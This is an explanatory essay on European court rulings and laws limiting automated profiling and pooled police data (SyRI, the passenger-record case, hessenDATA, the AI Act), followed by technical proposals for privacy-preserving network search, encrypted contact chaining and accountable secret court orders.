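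On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the rules on SyRI had no binding effect. The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who had criticised SyRI in a brief to the court, called the judgment a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law. The government did not appeal.

The SyRI ruling does not require a government to publish every indicator. The court objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate", so it might have upheld SyRI if an independent examiner had had full access to the model. The court also refused to order the government to release its models or delete the data, and it left in force the separate article that lets agencies share records to fight fraud.

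### The Dutch partnership law

The Dutch government built on that freedom to share data. Its Data Processing by Partnerships Act covers standing partnerships between agencies, including regional centres against organised crime, a group that traces unexplained wealth, and "care and safety houses" for people with several problems at once. Critics called the bill "Super SyRI". In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised the Senate to reject it, but the Senate approved it in June 2024. The act began to take effect in March 2025.

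The act addresses some of the court's objections. A person must check the results of automated analysis before a partnership passes them on, and partnerships may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace or check. In other ways the act goes further than SyRI. The police could only receive SyRI's reports, but they are full partners in the organised crime centres, alongside municipalities and the tax administration. A flag can therefore reach a tax inspector and a detective at the same time. Some partnerships also include private organisations such as banks.

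Supporters of pooling data argue, fairly, that gangs exploit the gaps between agencies. A municipality may see only an application for a café licence, while the tax office sees that the applicant has no income and the police know that his brother launders money. But having a brother who launders money is not an offence, and the applicant may have borrowed the money for the café from someone else. To explain this, he would need to know why the partnership flagged him.

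### Air passengers: five wrong matches in six

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to national passenger information units. A record includes the itinerary, contact, payment and baggage details, and the other people on the same booking, so it reveals links between travellers as well as their movements. Software compares the records with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with "pre-determined criteria", which describe travel behaviour that police associate with terrorism or serious crime.

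Belgium extended the system to flights and other transport within the EU. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's constitutional court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

The CJEU (2022) had an error figure from real use, which courts in this field rarely have. According to a European Commission document, human reviewers rejected at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019. Its precision was therefore at most 17%, and a match that survived review still did not prove that the passenger had done anything wrong. This is much higher than the roughly 1% that SKYNET might have achieved, presumably because many matches came from lists of people the police already wanted. The figure combines list matches with pattern matches, so it does not show how well the travel patterns work.

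The CJEU acknowledged that the number of false positives was "fairly substantial" but did not strike down the directive. It noted that the system had already identified some passengers who posed a risk, and held that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human check that follows. A 2023 article in Verfassungsblog, a German blog on constitutional law, objects that the court never explained how many false positives would be too many.

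That omission matters more for patterns than for lists, because terrorists are rare among passengers. If one passenger in a million is a terrorist and the criteria wrongly flag one innocent passenger in a thousand, about 999 in every 1,000 matches will be wrong. Such a system would not clearly break any limit set by the judgment, provided that staff review every match.

The court set demanding rules for the review. A member of staff must examine each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and look for discrimination as well as error. The unit may pass a name to the police only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion, and the police must give more weight to the reviewer's conclusion than to the software's result. The criteria must cover exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and the unit must keep a record of every check. A reviewer who approved each name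 in 20 seconds, as one of the Israeli officers described, would find it very hard to meet these rules.

#### Self-learning systems

The CJEU held that the directive's word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning artificial intelligence systems that can change the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. The court reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, a reviewer can't check it and a passenger can't challenge it in court.

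The rule is less clear for a model that learns from past cases and then stays fixed, such as the NSA's random forest. Its weights do not change in use, and a person could approve them beforehand, so the ruling permits it on a narrow reading. But a forest of 500 trees can be just as hard to explain as a system that keeps learning, so the ruling excludes both kinds of model if the court's reason matters more than its wording.

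The judgment also deals with secrecy in more detail than the SyRI ruling. During the administrative procedure, the authorities don't have to show a passenger the criteria, but they must enable him to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that he can decide whether to sue. If he sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

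The court also ruled that the units may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that the police are seeking or have placed under alert, not with an intelligence service's general files. CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the court's press release, adds that a state may not apply the system to all flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. The directive let units keep records for five years, but Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a politician's press release, notes that the limit for most passengers is now six months.

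### Purpose limitation in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, Palantir's data analysis software, for its police and named it hessenDATA. To justify its use, the state mainly cited the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while police forces failed to connect the cases. Hesse said police could miss valuable clues because each of their databases had its own users and rules. Hamburg passed a law allowing similar analysis in 2019 but never used it.

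The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes the system in Hesse. The platform automatically drew on three police databases, and officers could add data from seized phones and from radio cell queries, which list the phones that connected to a mast. The 2,099 people with access used it in about 14,000 cases a year, of which 2,000 concerned a danger and 12,000 were precautions against future crimes. The civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenged Hamburg's law together with journalists and lawyers, according to its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

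German law protects "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide how others use information about her. The main rule under this right is purpose limitation, which the Federal Constitutional Court applies as follows:

- **Same purpose.** An authority may reuse its data as a lead if it is performing the same task and protecting the same interests, such as life or property. It does not need a fresh suspicion.
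- **New purpose.** A law must permit the change. If the police obtained the data by intrusive means, the court asks whether they could lawfully collect it again, by equally intrusive means, for the new purpose. The data must also offer a specific lead in the new case.
- **Bugged homes and hacked computers.** The police may reuse this data only if there is an acute danger or at least a "sufficiently identifiable" one.

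Suppose the police tap Ben's phone in a murder inquiry and hear him mention stolen bicycles. They may not use the recording to find the thief, because they couldn't have tapped his phone for that purpose. They may use it if they hear about a planned kidnapping.

A transfer from one authority to another counts as a new purpose, even if the data ends up on the same computer. Software can apply these rules only if each record has a label showing where it came from and why the police collected it. At the hearing in December 2022, everyone agreed that the police were not labelling their data.

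### Weighing the data, the method and the threat

The judges thought purpose limitation might not be enough for software like Gotham. The principle dates from a time when officers compared files by hand, and the amount of work limited what they could discover. A computer can combine the same records into a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships. This is a further intrusion and needs its own justification, which depends on what the law allows:

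| Data the law permits | Method it permits | What must justify the search |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly defined | Finds only what an officer could have found more slowly | Purpose limitation may be enough |
| Limited | Limited, with no self-learning software | Either an identifiable danger or a threat to a particularly weighty interest |
| Broad, including bystanders | Open search for patterns, profiles or scores for dangerousness | Both an identifiable danger and a threat to a particularly weighty interest |

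Particularly weighty interests include life, physical safety, liberty and the security of the state. A danger is identifiable only if specific facts indicate what kind of attack or crime might happen, roughly when, and who may be involved. A tip that a named man plans to bomb a market next month would qualify, but general knowledge about what bombers tend to buy would not.

A state can therefore choose between powerful software with strict conditions and weaker software with looser ones. It can make a search less intrusive by leaving out data from other agencies, requiring officers to add files by hand, or making them start from a known fact. Looking for dangerous places is also less intrusive than looking for dangerous people. The intrusion is particularly serious when a machine scores how dangerous someone is.

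Hesse and Hamburg set almost no limits on which data the police could analyse or how, yet allowed searches to prevent future crimes before any danger was identifiable. Both states said the police did much less in practice than the law allowed. The court replied that it had to judge what the law made possible. It struck down Hamburg's provision at once and let Hesse use its own until 30 September 2023 under strict conditions. The power to search when there was already a danger stayed in force, but about 86% of Hesse's searches had relied on the part of the law the court ruled against.

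#### Witnesses and bystanders

The data on people who were never suspects made the intrusion much worse. Hesse's case management system held records of everyday police work, including complaints, traffic accidents and the names of witnesses. The state's interior ministry told the court that nobody in the system was "uninvolved", because a person became involved as soon as the police recorded something about them.

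In a graph, this definition can lead software to flag people who have only helped the police. Suppose Ana reports a burglary in March and gives a statement about a car crash she sees in June. The accident report links her to one of the drivers, Ben, whom the police suspect of dealing drugs. If the burglar turns out to be one of Ben's customers, Ana has two links to the same group, and software that looks for unusual clusters may pick her out.

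Radio cell queries add far more such links. Each query produces about 100,000 records, and Hesse had two years of these records available. The ministry said the police used them only when there was already a danger, but no sufficiently clear rule limited their use to such cases.

The police have a good reason to want this data, since a witness may be the only connection between two crimes. The court objected to a law that exposed large numbers of bystanders to investigation when the police could not yet identify any danger, but it did not ban the use of the data. It also noted that a search lasting seconds is less intrusive for people who produce no match.

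The court did not decide whether the states had complied with purpose limitation or provided enough oversight, because the claimants had not argued these points in enough detail. It also had no figures for how often hessenDATA was wrong, but it said that complex software needs safeguards against high error rates, possibly including state monitoring of the software's performance over time.

### Palantir in Germany since the ruling

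The judgment gave other states a guide to writing a lawful version, and many used it. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation since 2023. Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws. In September 2026, complaints against two of the new laws were pending before the constitutional court.

On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that the state would create a legal basis for VeRA, its version of Palantir's software, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria also had experts examine the source code. This was a sensible response to the fear that a foreign supplier could secretly copy police data, a risk the court had mentioned. But checking for hidden access doesn't establish whether the links and matches are reliable. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenged Bavaria's law in July 2025, and this is presumably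 one of the two pending complaints.

North Rhine-Westphalia also uses Palantir's software. Baden-Württemberg signed a five-year contract for about €25 million in March 2025, before it had a law allowing the police to use the software. Its parliament passed one that November. Signing first weakened parliament's position, because refusing would have meant paying for software the police could not use.

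The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) criticises the draft laws for doing nothing to stop officers from searching all the pooled data for one relevant item. She also argues that the drafts do not adequately address discrimination, human control or access to the courts.

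Other German critics focus on the data. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) point out that the court explained in detail how to make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include, but that lawmakers have made little use of this advice. This is understandable from the police's perspective, since any excluded database may contain the missing clue. But the new laws therefore rely mostly on strict conditions for each search, and an outsider can rarely check whether an officer had evidence of a danger.

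Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the new laws' storage rules alone make them unconstitutional, before anyone runs a search. The police copy records on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool, and the laws set no time limits or minimum conditions for storing them there. Even if the police already hold these records lawfully, pooling them adds a risk, because one careless or malicious officer can then reach everything at once. If the constitutional court agrees with Botta, stricter conditions for individual searches won't make the laws constitutional.

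### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. A system that predicted crime from a person's debts, address and type of car would fall under the ban.

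The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked directly to criminal activity, such as fingerprints at the scene. The word "solely" is difficult to apply because a police force could add one tip to a profile and claim that the score no longer depends on profiling alone, much as an FBI agent can cite one reason besides an interest in someone's speech. Courts will have to decide how much the extra fact must contribute.

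Most other police systems that profile people count as "high-risk" and remain legal. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools regularly fall into this category. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, check the quality of training data and design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. A police force must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and assign competent staff to oversee it.

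These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 unless their design changes significantly. The ban on prediction from profiling alone already applies.

The act covers only software that infers its outputs, not programs that just follow rules written entirely by people. SyRI's "simple decision tree" might therefore have escaped it, although the system's secrecy would have been just as harmful. The act also exempts systems that authorities use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Intelligence services therefore avoid its duties, as British ones avoid some data protection rules.

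### One detector, three users

Suppose a police force, a tax office and an intelligence service in Germany share a detector. It links people through addresses, bank transfers and phone contacts, learns from past cases, and scores everyone for the risk that they finance terrorism. Ana once sent €400 to Ben for a used sofa. Ben later sent money to a banned group, and Ana now has a high score.

| User and task | Data protection law | AI Act | Main limit on the search |
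|---|---|---|---|
| Police, preventing attacks | National law based on the EU's 2016 police directive | Ban if the score rests solely on profiling; otherwise high-risk | Identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest |
| Tax office, checking returns | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Usually outside the high-risk police category | Proportionality and purpose limitation |
| Tax office, investigating tax crime | National law based on the police directive | As for the police | Proportionality and purpose limitation |
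| Intelligence service, protecting national security | National law on the service | Exempt if the use is exclusively for national security | German constitution and Article 8 of the human rights convention |

The tax office appears twice because the applicable EU data protection law depends on the task as well as on who is using the data. The CJEU explained in the passenger case that the police directive applies only if a competent authority is dealing with crime or threats to public security. The bank that supplies the data on Ana's transfer is not such an authority, so the GDPR covers its processing.

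The police face the clearest legal limits. The AI Act forbids them to use Ana's score to predict that she will commit a crime if the score comes only from her profile. They could use the detector to assess Ben, because his transfer to the banned group is a verifiable fact. Under the German ruling, they would still need an identifiable danger to search everyone's records. If the detector kept adjusting itself, a search before such a danger arose would be unlawful whatever its purpose. The police also could not add airline bookings to the graph, because the passenger units may compare bookings only with databases of wanted people and alerts.

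The tax office may look at unusual payments to check whether Ana owes tax, but a score for terrorist financing is weak evidence of that. Using the score to assess tax would be a new purpose and would need its own legal basis. The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The Hague court had left that question open for SyRI's risk reports. So if the tax office blocked Ana's refund mainly because of her score, an official's signature on the letter might not make the decision lawful. If it refused to explain the score at all, she could rely on the reasoning in the SyRI judgment, which doesn't bind German courts but applies a convention that binds Germany.

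The intelligence service has the most freedom. EU law leaves national security to the member states, so neither the GDPR nor the police directive governs the service's own analysis. The exemption doesn't cover the shared detector, because a system that also serves the police and the tax office is not exclusively for national security. The service could avoid the AI Act by running a separate copy, but the German constitution would still apply. DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities, applies the 2023 ruling to intelligence services as well as the police.

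The separate copy creates a new risk when the service sends Ana's name to the police. The transfer is a change of purpose, so the police have to ask whether they could have collected the underlying data themselves for their own investigation. The police directive also requires them, as far as possible, to distinguish facts from personal assessments, and suspects from witnesses and other people. If the service sends only a name and a score, the police can't meet either requirement, because they don't know that the score is based on a payment for a sofa or how the service found out about it.

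## Searching a network while protecting the innocent: two technical proposals

European courts' limits on searching pooled records work only if agencies obey them and someone checks. Some computer scientists have tried to build limits into the search itself. They accept that an agency may look for a suspect's accomplices, but try to reduce what the search reveals about everyone else.

One 2016 proposal adds random noise to the order in which an agency investigates people, so that its arrests reveal little about bystanders. Another 2016 proposal keeps phone records encrypted during contact chaining and requires several agencies to agree before anyone can read a name.

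### How an arrest can expose a bystander

Suppose the police have arrested Ben, a doctor, for insurance fraud. His niece Ana has done nothing wrong. Her small town has two other doctors, Dan, who treats a rare and stigmatised disease, and Eve, who treats sports injuries. Both are committing the same fraud, separately from Ben and from each other. The police have money for one more arrest and choose the doctor who shares more contacts with Ben. If Ana is Dan's patient, Dan shares one contact with Ben and Eve shares none, so they arrest Dan. If she is Eve's patient, they arrest Eve. A neighbour who knows that Ana is Ben's niece can work out from the arrest which doctor she sees.

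This example is adapted from one in AAU's *Researchers Balance Privacy/Security in Network Analysis*, a feature about the first proposal. Ana is exposed because she is the only link between the two doctors. In the feature, Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained that if many innocent people had connected the doctors, each would have had plausible deniability.

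### Differential privacy for a protected group

Kearns had served on a National Research Council committee which concluded that no technology could fully replace bulk collection. He and his colleagues then looked for a way to limit the harm. Kearns, Roth and colleagues, in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), start from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result of an analysis can depend on one person's data. Take two networks, $G$ and $G'$, that are identical except for one person's links. A search method $A$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

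$$\Pr[A(G) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(G') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Kearns and colleagues call $e^{\varepsilon}$ the risk multiplier, which is about 1.05 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Suppose Ana would have a 10% chance of some harm, such as losing her job, if the police searched a network with made-up links in place of hers. Using her real links can raise that chance to about 10.5% at most.

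A search for criminals can't offer this protection to everyone, because its results must depend heavily on the criminals' links. Kearns and colleagues therefore divide the population into targets and protected people. They require the inequality to hold only when $G$ and $G'$ differ in the links of one protected person, and call this protected differential privacy. It hides a protected person's links, but not links between targets or which group anyone belongs to.

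### The search step by step

The agency doesn't know in advance who is a target. It can find out by investigating someone, for instance by reading her emails, but it can afford only a limited number of investigations. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with one known target.
2. Investigate that person's contacts, beginning with the closest. Whenever an investigation confirms a new target, investigate that person's contacts too. Stop when every remaining contact has turned out to be innocent.
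3. For everyone not yet investigated, measure closeness to the confirmed targets, for example by counting shared contacts.
4. Add a random amount, positive or negative, to each person's closeness score.
5. Investigate people in order of these noisy scores until one proves to be a target. Then return to step 2 with that person as the new starting point.

Outsiders see only what happens to the confirmed targets. Step 2 needs no noise because the agency investigates every contact of every confirmed target, so it finds the same targets whatever links the innocent contacts have. The jump to a new group does need noise, because it can depend on a single innocent person like Ana.

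The average size of the noise, ignoring its sign, is the sensitivity of the closeness measure divided by $\varepsilon$. Sensitivity is the most that one protected person's links can change a target's score. Ana can change a count of shared contacts by only 1, so with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 the noise must have an average size of 20. Other measures, such as a count of paths of up to three hops, need far more noise. If people have up to 100 contacts each, one person could affect as many as 20,000 of those paths between a target and the others.

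In Ana's case, noise changes the chance that the police arrest Dan and not Eve:

| Average size of the noise | If Ana is Dan's patient | If Ana is Eve's patient |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 72% | 28% |
| 20 | 51% | 49% |

With the largest amount of noise, a neighbour learns almost nothing about Ana from Dan's arrest.

Privacy weakens as the search finds more separate groups of targets. If the agency finds $k$ groups, the total $\varepsilon$ is $(k-1)$ times the value for one jump. The total does not grow with the number of people investigated, so the method is well suited to a few large conspiracies and much less suited to many small ones.

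### The price of noise

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on two public networks: 235,710 actors linked by shared films and 956,043 researchers linked by shared papers. They simulated the targets with an "infection" that spread at random from one person to their contacts. They then made some of the infected people immune, which broke the rest into separate groups. The table summarises 200 runs on the film network, with noise of average size 20.

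| How the targets were grouped | Targets found with noise, compared with the same search without it |
|---|---|
| One group much larger than the others | Almost as many |
| Several fairly large groups | Fewer on average, though more in some runs |
| Only small groups | Slightly fewer, and both searches found few |

The risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17 in the first case and stayed below 2 in all three. These figures may be too low. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, gives a proof for a search that can also give up after too many failures. That proof requires noise four times as large for the same $\varepsilon$. With the same noise, a multiplier of 1.17 would instead be about 1.9, and one just below 2 would be nearly 16.

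The tests also favour the method because the simulated targets spread along links, which guaranteed that they would be near each other. Real offenders who avoid contact with one another would be much harder to find this way, whether or not noise is added.

The noise that protects Ana's privacy can also lead the agency to investigate more innocent people. Suppose a hidden accomplice shares 100 contacts with the known targets, while 100,000 innocent people share none. Without noise, the agency investigates the accomplice before any of them. With noise of average size 20, an average of about 1,200 innocent people would rank above him by chance. If he shared only five contacts, about 44,000 would. The true number should often be lower, because the search needs only one member of a new group to score well, and step 2 then finds the rest.

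Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects informational privacy, meaning what outsiders can deduce about someone's links, but causes more "intrusion", meaning investigations of innocent people. They point out that investigating the entire population, which few people would call private, would satisfy their definition perfectly because the result would not depend on anybody's links.

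Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* that collecting the network and investigating people in it are both intrusive. He thought it more important to make the government justify its actions publicly. Kearns agreed that the method can't guarantee that innocent people will escape investigation. I think Tien is right about collection, but the method still helps if the agency already holds the data and would follow links from suspects anyway.

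### Contact chaining on encrypted records

The second proposal would leave the phone records with the phone companies. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Privacy-Preserving Lawful Contact Chaining* (2016), designed a way to follow links from a suspect's number, as the NSA did, without revealing to the agencies whose numbers they have reached. Each search needs a warrant that specifies a target number, a maximum number of hops and a contact limit. The companies answer only requests that every participating agency has signed.

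1. The agencies send the target's number, in encrypted form, to the company that serves it.
2. The company decrypts the number and encrypts it again with the keys of all the agencies, so that none of them can read it alone. It also returns the number of each contact, encrypted so that only the contact's own phone company can read it.
3. The agencies pass each encrypted contact to the right company, which repeats the process up to the maximum number of hops.
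4. If a number has more contacts than the limit, the agencies discard its contacts and go no further along that route.

The contact limit stops the search from spreading through voicemail services and pizza restaurants, which link thousands of strangers. The restaurant's number stays in the results, but the search doesn't use it to add the restaurant's other customers. The limit doesn't apply to the target, whose contacts are of interest even if the target is a business.

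The agencies end up with a list of encrypted phone numbers. They also learn other details, including how many numbers are on the list, how many hops each is from the target and which company serves it, though a modified version hides the company from them. Each company learns the target's number and which of its own customers are on the list. The encryption gives stronger protection than the codes that hide employees' names in workplace monitoring, because a single employer controls those codes.

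#### Finding the few numbers that matter

The agencies compare the encrypted list with other encrypted lists and decrypt only the numbers that appear on all of them. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) explains how. The initial encryption is randomised, so the same number looks different on each list. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary layer that always turns the same number into the same code. Once all of them have done this, they can spot matching codes without knowing the numbers behind them. If there are far more matches than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key so that nobody can read the matching numbers.

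Segal and colleagues illustrate this with the "High Country Bandits", who robbed several banks. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near three of the banks during the robberies. Only one phone had been present each time, and its owner was one of the robbers. With encrypted lists, the FBI could have found that phone without seeing the other numbers.

The team tested chaining on data from Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users. They divided the users among four simulated phone companies and had three simulated agencies search them. They timed the comparison of lists separately.

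| Task | Encrypted numbers | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | 937 | 7 seconds |
| Chaining | 27,338 | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Chaining | 149,535 | 10.4 minutes |
| Comparing lists | 150,000 | 10.5 minutes |

The second row is about the size of a three-hop search in which everyone has 30 contacts. At the average speed in these tests, processing the roughly 1.7 million numbers per target that the NSA received in 2018 would take about two and a half hours. It could take longer in practice because real phone companies have larger databases and different equipment, but speed does not seem a good reason to reject the method.

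A match still proves nothing by itself, because it can occur by chance. If a country has 50 million phones and two suspects each have 27,000 people within three hops, about 15 numbers would appear on both lists by chance, and many more if the suspects lived in the same city. Segal and colleagues describe contact chaining as "suspicion by association" and regard this as ordinary police work. They want agencies to delete the data of anyone who is cleared.

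They also suggest comparing the results with an encrypted terrorist watch list. Any error in the list would then carry over into the search. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist, was on a US watch list and had contacts among militants, so this search could have singled him out while working as designed.

#### If the agencies work together

The protection depends on at least one agency refusing to collude with the others, and on no phone company secretly helping an agency. Segal and colleagues suggest three agencies, one for each branch of government. A court and a body answering to the legislature could then each block a search that the police wanted. If the FBI, Homeland Security and the IRS held the keys instead, the check would be much weaker, because all three are under the same president and could follow the same order.

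The design also assumes that everyone carries out the steps correctly, even if they are curious about the data. Segal and colleagues leave open how to stop a rogue agent from altering the companies' data to incriminate someone. They suggest that the agents could be required to prove mathematically that they followed the rules.

### Public commitments to secret orders

A different team applied that idea to court orders for electronic records, which judges often seal so that suspects don't learn of an investigation. Courts then forget many of these orders, which stay secret indefinitely. Secrecy also makes abuse easier. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

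*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public ledger to which courts, agencies and companies can add entries that nobody can delete. When a judge signs an order, the court posts a cryptographic commitment to it. In the test version, the commitment is a short code computed from the order's text and a random string. The code reveals nothing about the order, but changing even one word of the order would produce a different code. When the seal expires, a member of the public can ask for the order and check that it matches the code.

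When an agency requests data from a company, it also posts a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request concerns the same account as a judge's order without revealing anything else. The company does the same for the data it hands over. A prosecutor with a forged order could not produce a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment. A similar requirement might have exposed the NSA's "alert list" much earlier, since most of its numbers had not passed the test of suspicion.

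The ledger can also supply statistics without revealing any court's figures. Each judge splits a number, such as how many orders she has issued to Google, into 12 random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each of 12 appeals courts. The appeals courts jointly compute the national total, and as long as one of them stays honest, nobody can reconstruct a judge's number. In tests, adding up figures from 1,000 simulated judges took under 20 seconds. Making a zero-knowledge proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took less than half a second.

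Frankle and colleagues admit that an agency and a company that collude can post nothing to the ledger. They rely on judges to notice the missing entries when the data becomes evidence in court. This is a reasonable safeguard in criminal cases, but most intelligence leads never reach a trial. The team suggests extending the system to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Goldwasser and Park had already proposed a cryptographic way to make secret law publicly accountable in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017). Even there, a ledger would show only whether an agency had followed its orders, and the public still couldn't tell if those orders were justified.

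### Private graph detectors since 2025

Applying differential privacy to a whole detector has proved harder than applying it to one search. A bank or welfare office may want outside experts to test fraud detectors on its private graph, with only the accuracy scores made public. Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data*, showed that even an accuracy score can expose someone. An attacker submits a detector that works properly if Ana and Ben are linked and guesses at random if they aren't. A high AUC (the chance that the detector ranks a fraudster above an innocent person) reveals the link.

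A similar simulated attack on a US government test of facial recognition software correctly identified 98 of 100 people in the private database, without any false matches. The team informed the agency that runs the test, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which took steps to make the attack harder.

The researchers then tried to prevent such attacks with the protected form of differential privacy. In an ordinary table of 10,000 innocent people, changing one person's record changes one score and moves the AUC by at most 0.0001. In a graph, one person's links can affect everyone's scores, and in the worst case the AUC can move from 0 to 1. Noise large enough to hide that change makes the result useless. The team tried dividing the graph into smaller parts and, separately, testing detectors on an artificial copy of it. Neither gave useful accuracy, even in tests with an $\varepsilon$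 of 5, which allows a risk multiplier of about 148.

*GLASS* (2026) describes a more limited use, detecting unusual whole graphs rather than unusual people within one. Its detector compares each new graph with examples of normal ones. In an optional private version, an institution releases a noisy summary of its normal graphs and keeps the originals. The privacy guarantee covers one complete graph at a time. If an office had a separate email graph for each day, the noise would hide whether any one day's graph was in the data, but Ana would have much weaker protection because she would appear in hundreds of them.

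### Who counts as protected

The search with noise requires someone to define a target, and the mathematics works equally well for any definition. In Xinjiang, officials could define a target as anyone with contacts abroad. The noise would hide the links of everyone else while the search helped the police find people like Ms. T, whose sister had phoned her from another country. AAU's feature acknowledges that the method can't determine which traits put a person in the target group.

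Noise doesn't correct a wrong judgement about an individual either. Kearns and colleagues assume that an investigation always establishes correctly whether someone is a target. If investigators wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent people they investigate, 10,000 such investigations will add 100 innocent people to the list of targets. Those 100 lose their protection, and in step 2 investigators move on to all their contacts. Kearns and colleagues also assume that investigations stay secret. If agents question Ana's colleagues, people may guess why the agents chose her, whatever the investigation finds.

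Encrypted contact chaining has the same gap. It can enforce a two-hop limit but can't verify whether the judge had good reason to approve the target.

### Whether any agency has adopted them

No agency is publicly known to have adopted either search method or the public ledger. Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford, who helped design encrypted chaining, answered sceptics a year after publishing it, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols* (2017). They accept that agencies may refuse to share control, or may get courts to set limits so high that they have no effect. They reply that this describes how surveillance works now and that voters could demand something better. Agencies might also come to want methods that independent experts have checked, because courts have rejected some evidence from searches without warrants.

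Other critics worried that officials might cite the proposals as proof that mass surveillance is harmless, even though the proposals cover only a few specific operations. They also worried that agencies might use the proposals to resist new phone and internet systems that create less metadata. Feigenbaum and Ford call both concerns reasonable, but argue that agencies will keep searching these records anyway and should do so with as little intrusion as possible.

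The tests ran in minutes, which convincingly answers the technical objections. The political objection is much harder to overcome, because an agency that can lawfully obtain the same records unencrypted has little reason to accept a system that lets another agency refuse to unlock them.
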